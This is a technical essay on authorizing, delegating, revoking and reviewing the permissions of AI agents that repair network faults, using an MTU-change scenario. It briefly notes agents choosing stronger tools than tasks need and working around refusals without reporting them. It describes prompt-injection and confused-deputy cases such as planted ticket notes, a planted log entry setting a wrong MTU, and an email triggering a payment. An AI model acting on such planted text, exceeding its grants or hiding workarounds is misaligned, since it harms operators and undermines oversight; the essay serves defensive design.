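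In the interview *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (Zorz, 2026), Immuta's security chief, Michael Scott, argues that agents should have less access than their users. He says that agents can complete tasks in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, and that one agent may serve several employees with different rights. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits the experiments in which agents chose stronger tools than their tasks required.

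*Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether an agent should inherit its owner's rights. It notes that a human identity gives existing security checks more context. A token can provide that context without granting all the owner's rights, for example by naming the engineer who owns the agent but permitting only two MTU changes.

### What makes a chain valid

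Number the grants in a chain from 1 to n, starting with the person and ending with the agent that acts. Let Pᵢ be the permissions in grant i and eᵢ its expiry time. The chain is valid if it meets five conditions:

1. Every grant is authentic, so a checker can verify that the stated grantor issued it and that nobody has altered it.
2. Every grantor had the right to delegate. The engineer must have authority over the link, and each later grantor must hold the previous grant, which must allow further delegation.
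3. No hop adds permissions: Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ.
4. No hop outlives its parent: eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ.
5. Nobody has revoked any grant in the chain.

The effective permission and expiry are then:

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

e = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

In a valid chain, the formulas give the permissions and expiry of the last grant. They matter more when a grant breaks condition 3 or 4, because the checker can then either refuse the whole chain or allow only what every grant permits. Refusal is safer for write access, since an agent that issues a grant wider than its own may be faulty or compromised. Allowing what every grant permits may be reasonable for reading counters, where a refusal would stall a diagnosis for little benefit.

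Comparing permissions means comparing their conditions as well as their names. Permission to set an MTU to 9,000 is narrower than permission to set it to any value, and a checker that compares only the name "set MTU" would miss the difference. If the checker can't compare the conditions of two grants, it should refuse the delegation.

Reece includes most of these conditions in a list of ten requirements and adds two that matter when tokens pass through several systems. The agent presenting a grant must prove that it holds a particular secret key, so that a thief can't use a copied grant. The checker must also be able to verify that no agent along the way has replaced the engineer's identity with someone else's.

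### The MTU repair as a chain

Suppose an engineer authorizes a coordinating agent to manage the repair until 04:00. The coordinating agent delegates the reading to a diagnosis agent and the writing to a change agent:

| Grant | From | To | Permissions | Expiry | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer | Coordinating agent | Read counters and MTUs around routers A and B; set the MTU on the link's two interfaces | 04:00 | Allowed |
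| 2 | Coordinating agent | Diagnosis agent | Read counters and MTUs around A and B | 03:00 | Not allowed |
| 3 | Coordinating agent | Change agent | Set the MTU on the two interfaces | 04:00 | Not allowed |

When the change agent requests a write at 02:30, the checker examines grants 1 and 3. Both are authentic, and neither has been revoked. The engineer has authority over the link, and the coordinating agent holds a grant that allows delegation. Grant 3 adds no permissions to those in grant 1 and ends no later. The change agent may therefore set the MTU on two interfaces until 04:00. The checker would refuse the same request from the diagnosis agent, whose chain consists of grants 1 and 2, because those grants share no write permission.

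The coordinating agent never needs to change an interface itself. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That* argues that only the agent that interacts with the outside world should hold the privilege to do so. In its example, a bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make a payment, and only the banking agent needs banking authority. Grant 1 could let the coordinating agent pass on the write permission but not use it. Ni and colleagues describe another option, in which one authorization request lists several permissions and the agent that should receive each. The engineer could then approve the whole division of work at once.

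Four changes would each break the change agent's chain:

| Fault | What grant 3 shows on its own | What the whole chain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grant 3 adds a third interface, on router C | An authentic, current grant for three interfaces | Grant 1 covers only two of them |
| Grant 3 expires at 05:00 | An authentic grant with an hour longer to run | Grant 1 ends at 04:00 |
| The engineer revokes grant 1 at 02:20 | An authentic, current grant for the right interfaces | Grant 1 is on the revocation list |
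| Grant 1 is missing | An authentic, current grant for the right interfaces | Nothing connects the coordinating agent to a person or system with authority |

In every case, a checker that looked only at grant 3 would accept it. The late expiry is easy to miss in testing because it makes no difference until 04:00. But at 04:30, the change agent could still write to the routers even though the maintenance window had closed.

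A revoked grant is hard to detect because revoking it changes neither its signature nor its contents. Without recent information about which grants are still in force, the checker can't distinguish a grant for a cancelled repair from one for an active repair.

An origin may be missing because of a harmless fault, such as a gateway dropping the first grant, or because the coordinating agent mistook a planted ticket note for an assignment. The checker should refuse the write in both cases and report which grant is missing. If the operator wants the agent to start repairs on its own authority, the first grant should come from a policy that allows this, which makes a system the origin of the chain.

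### When every grant is valid but the action is wrong

In the confused deputy problem, a program with strong permissions uses them for a party that lacks them, because the program can't tell which authority applies. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credential.

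Intersecting permissions would stop that payment, because the user authorized only reading. It would also stop a contractor who is allowed to change only office links from getting an agent with broader permissions to change a backbone link, if the chain includes the contractor's permissions.

The method fails when the weaker party supplies information instead of authority. Suppose a planted log entry leads the diagnosis agent to report to the coordinating agent that the design MTU is 1,400. The coordinating agent then asks the change agent to set that value. Grants 1 and 3 are valid, and they allow the write because they don't fix the value. The diagnosis agent has no permission to make this change, but its report determined the value that was set.

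If the diagnosis agent were added to the change agent's chain, no diagnosis could lead to a repair, because the diagnosis agent has no write permissions and the intersection would be empty. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep separate records of who passed authority to whom and where information came from, and consult both when an agent requests an action. For the MTU task, the controller could require the value to come from the design database. A grant that fixed the value at 9,000 would have the same effect.

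Reece notes that a valid chain also doesn't cover actions that bypass it, such as a change made through a cached session or the engineer's own login.

Silverlock proposes a control called the Trust Ratchet, which limits how agents on one task can combine their permissions. Suppose the diagnosis agent requests router A's full configuration, while another agent on the task can send messages to a vendor's support portal. The system removes access to the portal from every agent on the task, and releases the configuration only after every enforcement point confirms the change. Nobody can restore the access during that task. This prevents text planted in one agent's input from causing another agent to send the configuration out.

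The Trust Ratchet targets data leaks, so it wouldn't prevent the wrong MTU. It can also block legitimate work, for example when the engineers need the vendor's help with the fault. They would have to start a new task, and any configuration data they carried into it would keep its restrictions.

An agent that serves several people at once is harder to control. Suppose an engineer who can view the whole network and a contractor who can view one region share an agent in a chat channel. If the agent answers the contractor from data it read for the engineer, it leaks that data. If it uses only data both may see, it becomes less useful to the engineer. Silverlock identifies no widely deployed system that solves this end to end, and cites a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy violations occurred in 15.8 to 50.9 percent of cases. Until a better solution exists, an operator can run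 a separate task for each person, with separate memory.

### What tokens prove about a chain

Grants have to travel between systems in some form, usually as signed tokens. Three designs cover different parts of the five conditions:

| Design | What a receiver can verify | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The server issued this token to this agent, acting for this person | Proof that earlier hops only narrowed the authority |
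| Transaction token | Nobody has changed the transaction's details since the token service issued it | A full record of the agents involved, and validity outside one organization |
| Token that holders can narrow | Each holder could add restrictions but not remove them | In simple versions, who added each restriction |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a standard for exchanging tokens. In the MTU task, the change agent would send the authorization server a token for the engineer, a token for itself, and the name of the service it needs to call. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token. An "act" field in the new token identifies the change agent as the current actor, and a second "act" field nested inside the first can identify the coordinating agent as a prior actor.

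RFC 8693 requires the receiver to base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. Prior actors are for information only. The controller can log that the coordinating agent took part, but it must not refuse the request for that reason. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes that receivers enforce policies on the full path, such as barring a user from a resource when a request passes through two particular agents. It suggests the "act" field as one way to record the path, but a receiver that follows RFC 8693 can't use the nested entries for prior actors to enforce such a policy.

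A separate field, "may_act", identifies who may act for the person. It helps the server check the right to delegate, but it doesn't limit what the delegate may do. The server's policy sets the new token's permissions, and the standard doesn't require them to be a subset of the old token's. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path. It proposes six profiles that supply these rules and differ in how much of the path a token discloses.

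In token exchange, a client that requests several permissions for several services is requesting every permission at every service, which can widen access by accident. For example, an agent might need to read the design database and write through the controller. A single request for "read" and "write" at both would also ask for permission to edit the database, which could defeat the check on the MTU value. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

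Ordinary access tokens usually work for more than one transaction. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds one in a log file or crash dump could use it to start a new transaction with different details. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses this with tokens that last minutes at most and apply to one transaction. The token can contain the action, the interface and the value 9,000. A central token service signs it, so each internal service that handles the request can detect any change to those details.

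Services normally pass the same transaction token along the whole call chain, so the token doesn't narrow permissions for each service. It identifies the person or system behind the transaction and the software that requested the token, but not necessarily every agent in between. The IETF draft *Transaction Tokens for Agents* would record those agents by replacing the token each time a new agent takes over, while keeping the original subject and actor unchanged.

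Transaction tokens can also break the rule that no hop's authority lasts longer than its parent's. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow the token service to issue a token that expires after the one it came from. If the engineer's grant ends at 04:00, a five-minute transaction token issued at 03:59 could work until 04:04. Operators who want a firm limit should configure the service to use the earlier of the two expiry times.

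Tokens that holders can narrow but not widen enforce part of the chain through cryptography. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, to which a holder can add restrictions on how, where, when and by whom someone may use them. The basic construction uses HMAC, a one-way function with a secret key k:

s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the two interfaces")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only until 03:00")

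The coordinating agent passes on the identifier, the restrictions and s₂, but not s₁. The change agent can use s₂ to add another restriction, but it can't compute s₁ from s₂, so it can't remove the time limit. The controller knows k, so it can recalculate the sequence and reject a token whose final value doesn't match.

An agent can narrow the permissions of a macaroon token without contacting a server, which is useful during an outage, but the operator then has no central record that the narrower token exists. The controller must also be able to check every restriction and refuse tokens that contain any it doesn't recognize. Basic macaroons don't prove who added each restriction, and anyone who has the secret root key can create new tokens. Surapani and colleagues describe newer tokens for agents that combine narrowing with the identity of each holder, but these are early proposals that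 depend on tool servers adopting them.

Narrowing a token's permissions works best if agents are free to do it. King and colleagues support limits on how far authority can be passed, such as letting an agent delegate only one level further. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* objects that such limits also block safer delegation. An agent at the limit that wants to run a program it only partly trusts can't give the program a narrower token, so it may hand over its own instead. For the change agent, a sensible compromise is to forbid delegation to other agents but let it create narrower tokens for programs it runs itself.

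### How revocation reaches later hops

When the engineer cancels the repair, every agent that received authority from grant 1 should lose it. Token exchange doesn't ensure this. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't closely link the old and new tokens, and that whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the system.

Revocation delays can add up along a chain of token exchanges. Suppose the coordinating agent, change agent and tool server each exchange the previous token for one that lasts five minutes, and the server handling each exchange checks only the token presented to it. The change agent could exchange the coordinating agent's token when it is nearly five minutes old, and the tool server could do the same with the change agent's token. The last token might then work for almost 15 minutes after the engineer revoked the original grant. If each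 token expires no later than the one before it, the longest delay is five minutes.

King and colleagues suggest that receivers tolerate differences of about five minutes between clocks, which could double the life of a five-minute token. A write token that short needs accurate clocks and a much smaller tolerance.

The operator can revoke a whole chain at once if every token derived from grant 1 carries that grant's identifier. A controller with this identifier on its revocation list refuses every token that carries it, including narrowed tokens that the operator never knew about. Each token also needs its own identifier, so that the engineer can stop the change agent without stopping the diagnosis.

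The revocation list has to reach every controller and tool server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a notification system that can report when a session has ended or a risk has risen. Receivers must then stop using cached tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. Notifications can get lost, so a controller should also track the age of its revocation list and refuse writes when the list is too old. The operator must close any sessions still open on the routers.

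### Whether existing standards are enough

The July 2026 authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs an identity. It combines identity systems for software with OAuth, token exchange and transaction tokens. Kasselman and colleagues argue that existing standards can be "applied or extended" to agents. Their main argument is that new protocols for agents tend to reinvent existing ones, don't work with each other, and discard decades of experience.

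Silverlock starts from BeyondCorp, Google's security model that checks the user and device behind each request instead of trusting the company network, and extends it to agents. The Agent Access Model argues that existing tools handle delegation across one hop better than delegation that spans many hops or involves several people. It says standards already provide much of what is needed when an agent acts for one person, but they lack limits that tighten as the task proceeds, coordinated enforcement at tools and on the network, and a common format for recording events.

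The two positions are closer than they first appear, because "extended" could cover almost any addition. In practice, they differ on whether a receiver can check a long chain for itself. Under RFC 8693 it can't, because it sees only the final permissions and has to trust the server that issued them. Reece supports Silverlock here, noting that token exchange gives an arbitrary receiver no way to verify that each hop narrowed the authority.

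This may not matter much within one operator's network. If a single authorization server handles every exchange, it can refuse any grant that adds permissions or expires too late. The MTU chain could therefore run on existing standards if the operator configures those checks. Kasselman and colleagues leave other work to the operator, including translating a task into permissions and choosing a policy format. They also acknowledge that the OAuth method for requesting a person's approval is poorly suited to an agent that needs approval midway through a task.

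Neither document reports tests of a working system, and both come from companies with products in this area. The draft's contributors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and Cloudflare sells network controls of the kind its model requires. The argument that single-server checks are enough is strongest within one operator's systems and weakens once a chain leaves them.

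### Chains that cross between operators

Suppose router A belongs to one operator and router B to another, and the faulty link connects their networks. The first operator's engineer has no authority over router B, so a grant from that engineer can't authorize the MTU change on it. The second operator has to authorize that change, either through a contract that lets its partner request MTU changes on shared links or through approval by its own engineer.

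King and colleagues propose a gateway at each boundary. The first operator's gateway exchanges its agent's token for one that the second operator accepts, and the second operator's gateway applies its own policy. The new token should permit only the MTU change on router B. The second operator can then let its own change agent make the change, so no outside agent needs a login to its routers.

The second operator also needs to know which person is behind the request. Ni and colleagues list the original agent's identity, the permissions and the context between agents as information to preserve across the boundary, but not the person's identity. Without the engineer's identity, or at least a stable reference to it, the second operator could trace the request to an agent but not to anyone accountable. However, sending the whole chain may reveal how the first operator organizes its systems.

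Receivers outside the organization that issued a transaction token must reject it, so the token can't be sent directly to a partner. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) proposes a way to send the partner the transaction's context without exposing internal credentials or token formats.

Reece wants the receiver to check a chain without contacting the organization that started it. This avoids delays and allows repairs when the link between the two operators is itself faulty. But a receiver relying on stored information may not have learned that the first engineer cancelled the repair. The operators need to agree on a maximum age for revocation information, after which the receiver refuses writes.

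A requirement for human approval must also remain in force when an agent passes authority on. Under Reece's proposal, the agent can make this requirement stricter but can't remove it. The approval must cover the exact action, including its arguments, and work only once. An approval to set an MTU of 9,000 on router B would then not permit setting it to 1,400, or making a second change an hour later.

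### Recording the path

The ICON requirement OBS-4, by Wu and colleagues, requires systems to record the paths by which agents delegate tasks, the messages between agents, and any human intervention, but it doesn't specify which fields each record should contain. Kasselman and colleagues give a minimum set, which includes the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, and an identifier that links related records. They leave out the agents in the middle of the delegation chain but recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole path.

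For a change on router A at 02:14, a useful record would combine the two:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transaction | One identifier, shared by every system that handles the repair |
| Origin | The engineer and the ticket |
| Path | Coordinating agent, change agent, tool server, controller |
| Grants | The identifiers of grants 1 and 3, with their permissions and expiry times |
| Action | Set the MTU on A's interface from 1,500 to 9,000 |
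| Decision | Permitted at 02:14, with the name of the component that decided |
| Information used | The design database entry and the diagnosis agent's report |

Investigating a confused deputy requires the last row. If the change agent had set the MTU to 1,400, the grants would look correct, and only the messages between agents would show that the value came from the diagnosis agent. The record should also include refused requests, since an attempt to add a third interface may be the first sign that the coordinating agent is compromised.

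The components that issue and check tokens should write these records. Silverlock warns against relying on a model's account of its actions, because planted text that changes what the model does can also change its explanation. The logs should contain token identifiers or hashes instead of complete tokens, because someone with access to the logs could reuse a complete token. OBS-5 adds protection against altered or missing entries.

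When a repair involves two operators, neither sees the whole path. Each can record its own part with a shared transaction identifier, so that investigators can join the records later. The operators should agree on that identifier before the repair starts, because timestamps from two clocks and two sets of agent names may not be enough to match the entries.

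## Reviewing permissions while agents are in service

An operator can use records of who acted under which grant to check whether an agent's permissions still fit its work. In a permission review, someone compares the agent's permissions with its assigned tasks and the permissions it has actually used, then decides whether to keep, narrow or remove each permission.

A task grant that expires at 04:00 hardly needs a review, but the roles, templates and accounts behind it last much longer. The agent's role limits what it can request, and a template lists the permissions for an MTU repair. The tool server and controller have their own accounts, and an inspection agent may keep read access all year. An error in the template recurs in every grant the credential service issues from it.

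### How a correct grant becomes wrong

Sun and colleagues argue that tests before deployment can't keep an agent stable in the long run. The changes that alter its behaviour can also make its permissions wrong when nobody has edited them:

| Change | Example | Effect on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The new model calls a configuration-restore tool that the old one ignored | A dormant excess permission becomes a practical danger |
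| New prompt | A diagnosis agent's instructions now tell it to fix the faults it finds | The grant is too narrow, and someone may widen it too far |
| Updated tool | The tool "set MTU" can now change any interface setting | Permission to call the tool now covers shutting an interface down |
| Router software upgrade | The MTU moves to another place in the YANG tree | The old rule matches nothing, and the router refuses the repair |
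| Recabling | Technicians move a hospital's line to an interface that the agent may change | The same rule now covers a more critical link |
| New duties | Another agent takes over MTU repairs | The first agent's write permission becomes excess |

Recabling is the hardest of these to notice because the rule, the account and the interface name all stay the same. A template that looks up the interface in the design database for each task avoids the problem if technicians keep the database current.

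Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions describes how an agent's access widens as it takes on new duties. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add a write role that is broader than intended and rarely revisit it. Each addition is small enough that nobody reconsiders the agent's combined permissions.

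Sun and colleagues want operators to track prompts, knowledge, tools and workflows as well as model versions, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the state an agent was in. Such a record would also help with permission reviews. If each approval lists the versions the approver considered, software can compare them every night with the versions in service and flag any mismatch.

### Events that should trigger a review

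These events call for a review, though most need only a narrow one:

- A new model or prompt. Before release, engineers replay old tickets in a lab and compare which tools the agent calls.
- An updated tool. The reviewer rechecks every grant that names it.
- A router software upgrade. An engineer tests one permitted write and one forbidden write on each affected type of router.
- A change in topology or in a link's importance. The reviewer rechecks grants that cover the interfaces involved.
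- A change in the agent's tasks or owner. This needs a full review.
- A sign of misuse, such as a write with no matching ticket. The operator suspends write access first and reviews it afterwards.
- An unusual number of refusals. They may come from a grant that is too narrow or from an agent that someone has misdirected.

Microsoft recommends regular access reviews and mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes materially. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* specifies quarterly reviews to find and remove unused permissions.

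If changes come at random times, a quarterly review leaves each one unexamined for about 45 days on average, and a yearly review for about six months. Starting a review whenever a change is recorded removes most of that delay, but it misses unrecorded changes, such as when a technician moves a cable without updating the database. Operators therefore also need regularly scheduled reviews.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers privilege reviews in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. Control AC-6(7) requires an organization to review users' privileges, check that the privileges are still needed, and reassign or remove them where necessary. The organization chooses which roles or classes of users to review and how often. NIST includes this control in its baselines for systems where a breach would have a moderate or high impact.

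NIST's control AC-2 requires organizations to review accounts periodically and to tell account managers when a user leaves or transfers, when someone's need for access changes, and when an account is no longer needed. NIST's definition of a user includes a process that acts for a person, so these rules can cover an agent working for an engineer. But the events in AC-2 concern people and accounts, so an operator that relies on it has to add new models, changed tools and moved cables to its own list of events.

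### A review from start to finish

Suppose an agent has handled MTU repairs for six months and its model is due for replacement. A full review could follow seven steps:

1. Collect the agent's permissions from every enforcement point, including the credential service, tool server, controller, TACACS+ server, management firewall and all 400 routers. Read them from the live systems, because the register lists only what someone remembered to enter.
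2. Work out what the agent can actually do through all these systems together.
3. Compare the result with the tasks the agent currently has, using the worksheet for each type of task.
4. Compare it with logged uses and refusals, and match each use to a ticket.
5. Decide whether to keep, narrow or remove each permission, make it available only on request, or add one that is missing.
6. Try out each removal before making it permanent.
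7. Record who decided, what evidence they had, which versions of the agent they considered and when the decision expires.

For step 2, the agent can carry out any action that every enforcement point on at least one path allows. If Gₚᵢ is the set of actions that enforcement point i allows on path p, the agent's real permissions are

E = ⋃ₚ ⋂ᵢ Gₚᵢ

Suppose the tool server would let the agent change the MTU on all 20,000 interfaces, but the routers' own rules allow it to change only two. The agent can then change two interfaces through the tool server. If it also has a forgotten SSH key with full access to three other routers, it can change their 150 interfaces too, for a total of 152. A reviewer who read only the tool server's policy would report 20,000, and one who read only the rules on the routers with the first two interfaces would report two. If a router can identify only a shared account,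 and not the agent using it, the reviewer must count everything that account can do.

Dangerous combinations of permissions need a separate review, as Microsoft also advises. Reviewers who check permissions one at a time would approve an agent that can both read router configurations and send messages to a vendor, because each permission looks acceptable on its own.

After steps 3 and 4, the reviewer might have these results:

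| Permission | Does a current task need it? | Logs for the past 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the MTU under a task grant | Yes | Six writes, all matching tickets | Keep |
| Restore the earlier MTU | Yes, if a repair fails | No use | Keep in the template |
| Reset a routing session | Yes, about twice a year | No use | Make available on request |
| Read full configurations on 400 routers | No | Used every night | Suspend and investigate |
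| Log in with an SSH key on three routers | No | No use | Remove at once |
| Read optical power on neighbouring routers | Yes | 11 refusals during repairs | Add |

Step 6 can begin with a trial that tests the narrower rules without refusing any calls. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a report-only mode that lets administrators judge the impact of some access policies before enforcing them. Microsoft (2026) describes this mode for users' sign-ins, but a tool server could do the same for agents by logging each call that the narrower rules would have refused. If no necessary call appears in the log for a few weeks, the operator could enforce the rules and keep a quick way to restore the old ones.

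During a report-only trial, the agent keeps the permission, so this method is wrong for the forgotten SSH key. The trial is also likely to miss rare tasks. If a task needs a permission twice a year on average, a 30-day trial has only about a 15 percent chance of catching a use. Replaying old tickets in a lab is a better test for rare tasks.

### Why a used permission may still be excess

The nightly configuration reads in the table show most clearly why step 4 is needed. An engineer may have asked for a one-off backup and forgotten to cancel it, or the agent may have followed an instruction planted in a ticket. Either way, the permission to read configurations has far more recorded uses than the permission to change the MTU, which the agent needs.

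AWS recommends a tool that generates an agent's policy from logs of its past access. This quickly removes permissions the agent has never used, but the new policy would also permit the nightly reads. Operators can reduce this risk by giving the tool only the log entries that match a ticket. Even then, using a permission doesn't prove that the agent needs it, because an agent may use a tool it could do without, like the terminal in PRISM's tests.

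Matching permission uses to tickets requires the same kind of records as tracing a delegation chain. Microsoft also recommends logging the role the agent used and its effective scope.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared how well different records revealed faults in 240 simulated agent runs, half of which had planted faults. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 percent of the faults. Full records, which also covered approvals, the origin of information and changes to the agent's memory, revealed 98.3 percent and raised no false alarms. The same researchers chose the faults and designed the records, so faults on a live network would probably be harder to catch. But one of the planted faults, in which the agent reused an old approval after a rollback, is a realistic problem for a review. If an agent repeats an MTU change this way, the second write comes from the right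 agent and goes to a permitted interface, so it looks like ordinary work in a log of tool calls.

Logs may also omit events. Wu and colleagues require the system that collects agents' records to support dynamic sampling, so that high data volumes don't overwhelm it (OBS-9). Sampling is reasonable for counter readings, but it can make a permission look unused. If the system keeps one event in ten, a permission that the agent used five times has a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of not appearing in the logs. The operator should therefore log every authorization decision.

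Refusals are as ambiguous as uses. According to AWS, a common mistake is to widen an agent's permissions after access errors without checking whether the access was legitimate. The 11 refused readings of optical power were probably false denials, because they happened on routers next to the fault while repairs were open. Eleven refused logins to a distant router with no open ticket would call for an investigation.

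### Permissions that an agent rarely needs

A common rule removes any permission that an account hasn't used for 90 days. Suppose an agent needs to reset a routing session twice a year on average, and each day is equally likely to bring the need, whatever happened on other days. The chance of no use in d days is

(1 − 2/365)^d

This gives about a 61 percent chance of no use in 90 days and a 13 percent chance in a full year, so the permission is more likely than not to look unnecessary at any one quarterly review. Over four quarterly reviews, the chance that at least one finds no use is 1 − 0.39^4, or about 98 percent. An operator who followed the rule strictly would almost certainly remove a necessary permission within a year. Reducing the chance of finding no use to below 5 percent takes about 18 months of logs.

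A review that removes unused permissions is even more likely to remove the undo permission. If the agent makes 12 MTU repairs a year and one in 20 fails, the chance of a year with no rollback is 0.95^12, or 54 percent. If the permission were removed after such a year, the operator would discover the problem when a repair failed and the agent couldn't undo it.

Faults also tend to cluster, because one software bug or storm can cause many at once. This makes the quiet periods between clusters longer than the formula predicts, so disuse is even weaker evidence that an agent doesn't need a permission. Pooling logs from similar agents provides stronger evidence. If ten agents each need the permission twice a year, and their needs are independent, the chance that none of them uses it in 90 days is below 1 percent.

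If an agent rarely needs a powerful permission, the operator should remove it from the agent's active permissions but let the agent request it through elevation. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends its system for temporary privileged access to cover AI agents. For network equipment, the credential service would keep a template for resetting a routing session, and an engineer would approve each use.

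Granting rarely used permissions on request works only if somebody can approve the request when the fault happens. An operator should practise the procedure at least once or twice a year, at night, on a test router. The exercise also shows whether the permission template still works after software upgrades. The log can't show this because the permission is rarely used. Permissions to undo a change are an exception and need to be part of the original task grant, because a failed repair leaves no time for another approval.

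### Raising and lowering an agent's level

Permission reviews happen every few months or after an event, but an agent's reliability can change within a day. CTL-9 in the ICON draft lets an agent earn broader access in stages and also requires a way to lower the agent's level during operation "based on assessment results". Wu and colleagues don't define the assessment. Their sample workflow mentions a trust score but doesn't explain how to calculate it.

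Evidence for a promotion accumulates slowly in service. By the same rule of thumb as for false denials, showing that fewer than 1 percent of an agent's repairs go wrong takes about 300 repairs without a failure, or 25 years at 12 repairs a year. Ten similar agents could supply the evidence in two and a half years, but operators will probably replace the model before then, and the old record will be less relevant to the new one. Most of the evidence for a promotion therefore has to come from tests on emulated networks.

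A demotion needs much less evidence than a promotion. One unexplained write to a live router is a good reason to return an agent to read-only access while engineers investigate, because an unnecessary demotion usually does less harm than a second bad write. The operator should still choose the metrics for demotion carefully. OBS-10 in the same draft lists failed tool calls, rollback rates, completed tasks and repair times among the metrics to collect. An agent whose grant is too narrow will have many failed calls and few completed tasks. If the system demotes the agent for this, the agent's results will get worse and it will lose more access. Refusals caused by the grant should therefore not count against the agent.

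### Access that follows a risk score

In October 2026 Microsoft announced a commercial system that continuously adjusts agents' permissions. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), each agent gets a risk score that rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organization intended. As the score rises, the system can remove write access while leaving read access, limit the data and network paths the agent can use, end temporary permissions early, require human approval for important actions, and finally shut the agent down. A related feature, Dynamic Permissions, grants access for one task and removes it when the task ends.

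*Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the score combines signals from identity, data, cloud, endpoint, network and runtime systems. AI agents called Guardian Agents supervise the other agents and step in as the risk rises. Digital Matters reports that the controls were in private preview in October and that a wider release was planned for November.

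A network operator could use such a score only at points that accept decisions from Microsoft's systems. A tool server might accept them, but a router that applies its own NACM rules to a local account would not. A score based on drift could also miss a planted MTU of 1,400, because the agent would behave almost as it does during a correct repair.

False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. Suppose an operator has 100 agents, and the score wrongly flags each one on 1 percent of days. That makes 365 false alarms a year. If there are also two real cases a year and the system catches both, only about one alarm in 180 is real, and engineers would soon start restoring access without investigating.

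Nobody yet knows whether real systems do better than this. Lagonsin's report gives no error rates for Microsoft's controls, and the ICON draft lists requirements but no test results. The closest measurements come from systems that adjust permissions within a single task, such as Heimdall, which gives human technicians access in stages.

### Tightening access when the network is in trouble

Under CTL-17, agents can lose write access when threats rise or when the network's health declines. Removing access makes sense during an attack, when a compromised agent could do great damage, but less so when the only problem is poor network health, because restoring it is often the agent's job.

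In the MTU task, lost packets lower the health of the link. If the system responds by making agents read-only, they can't start the repair, so the link keeps losing packets and the restriction stays in place. Worse, the restriction may take effect after the agent has changed router A but before it has changed router B.

An operator can avoid most of this with a few rules:

- Threat and health get separate thresholds. A suspected break-in can make every agent read-only, while poor health blocks only work unrelated to the fault.
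- A change that has begun either finishes or rolls back before write access ends, unless the agent making the change is itself under suspicion. In that case the controller does the rollback.
- The restriction covers the affected region or type of agent and expires unless somebody renews it.
- An engineer can override it for one named repair.

The draft supports the last rule. CTL-12 ranks human operators first, followed by supervising agents, orchestration software and working agents, and lets instructions from a higher level override those from a lower one.

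Wu and colleagues also require a pause that preserves the agent's place in the task while people decide what to do (INT-1). A pause is less disruptive than removing permissions, but the router's rollback timer keeps running. With a 15-minute timer, the router would undo a good repair during a 20-minute pause. The pause procedure must therefore include telling the engineer how much time is left on the timer.

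Tightening permissions also depends on systems sharing information. The TACACS+ server may record an agent's account trying to log in to a third router, while the credential service, which has no record of the attempt, keeps renewing the agent's tokens. The Shared Signals Framework can carry a warning about the attempt between systems that support it, though most routers would need another program to send warnings for them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the framework for agents, but their draft reports no trial of it with agents.

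An attacker could also forge a warning to disable the repair agent just before causing a fault. Systems that receive a warning should check who sent it and whether the sender is authorized to report on the agent. They should also trace each warning to its source, because two systems repeating the same alarm can look like independent evidence. Access should be restored only after a person or a separate check confirms that the cause has been resolved, not just because the warnings have stopped.

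### Measuring whether reviews work

OBS-10 covers the health and efficiency of agents but names no measure of the permissions they hold. Four figures would fill most of that gap:

| Measure | Calculation | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of permissions unused | Permissions with no use in the past year ÷ all permissions held | An agent can change the MTU on 20,000 interfaces and changed 24, so 99.88% are unused | Rare but necessary permissions count as unused |
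| Age of the oldest privileged grant | Days since the first issue of the oldest active write permission | 410 days | Automatic renewal can reset the date |
| Time to revoke | Time from the decision until the last enforcement point refuses the agent | Nine days | An average hides the slowest router |
| False denials | Tasks with at least one wrong refusal ÷ all tasks | 3 of 60 tickets, or 5% | An agent may work around a refusal without reporting it |

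When an agent's access is revoked, the slowest device matters because someone with the agent's old credential needs only one router that still accepts it. If 399 routers drop the agent's access in 30 seconds and one takes nine days, the average is only 33 minutes. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling an agent and rotating its credentials as seriously as they test product features. Such a drill would measure how long the slowest device takes without waiting for an incident.

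Reviews should report the share of unused permissions together with the rate of false denials. A manager judged only on unused permissions can get a perfect score by removing every permission the agent didn't use last quarter, but work on the next unusual fault will then stall. Weighting each permission by its risk also helps, because an unused permission to restart routers then counts for more than an unused permission to read counters.

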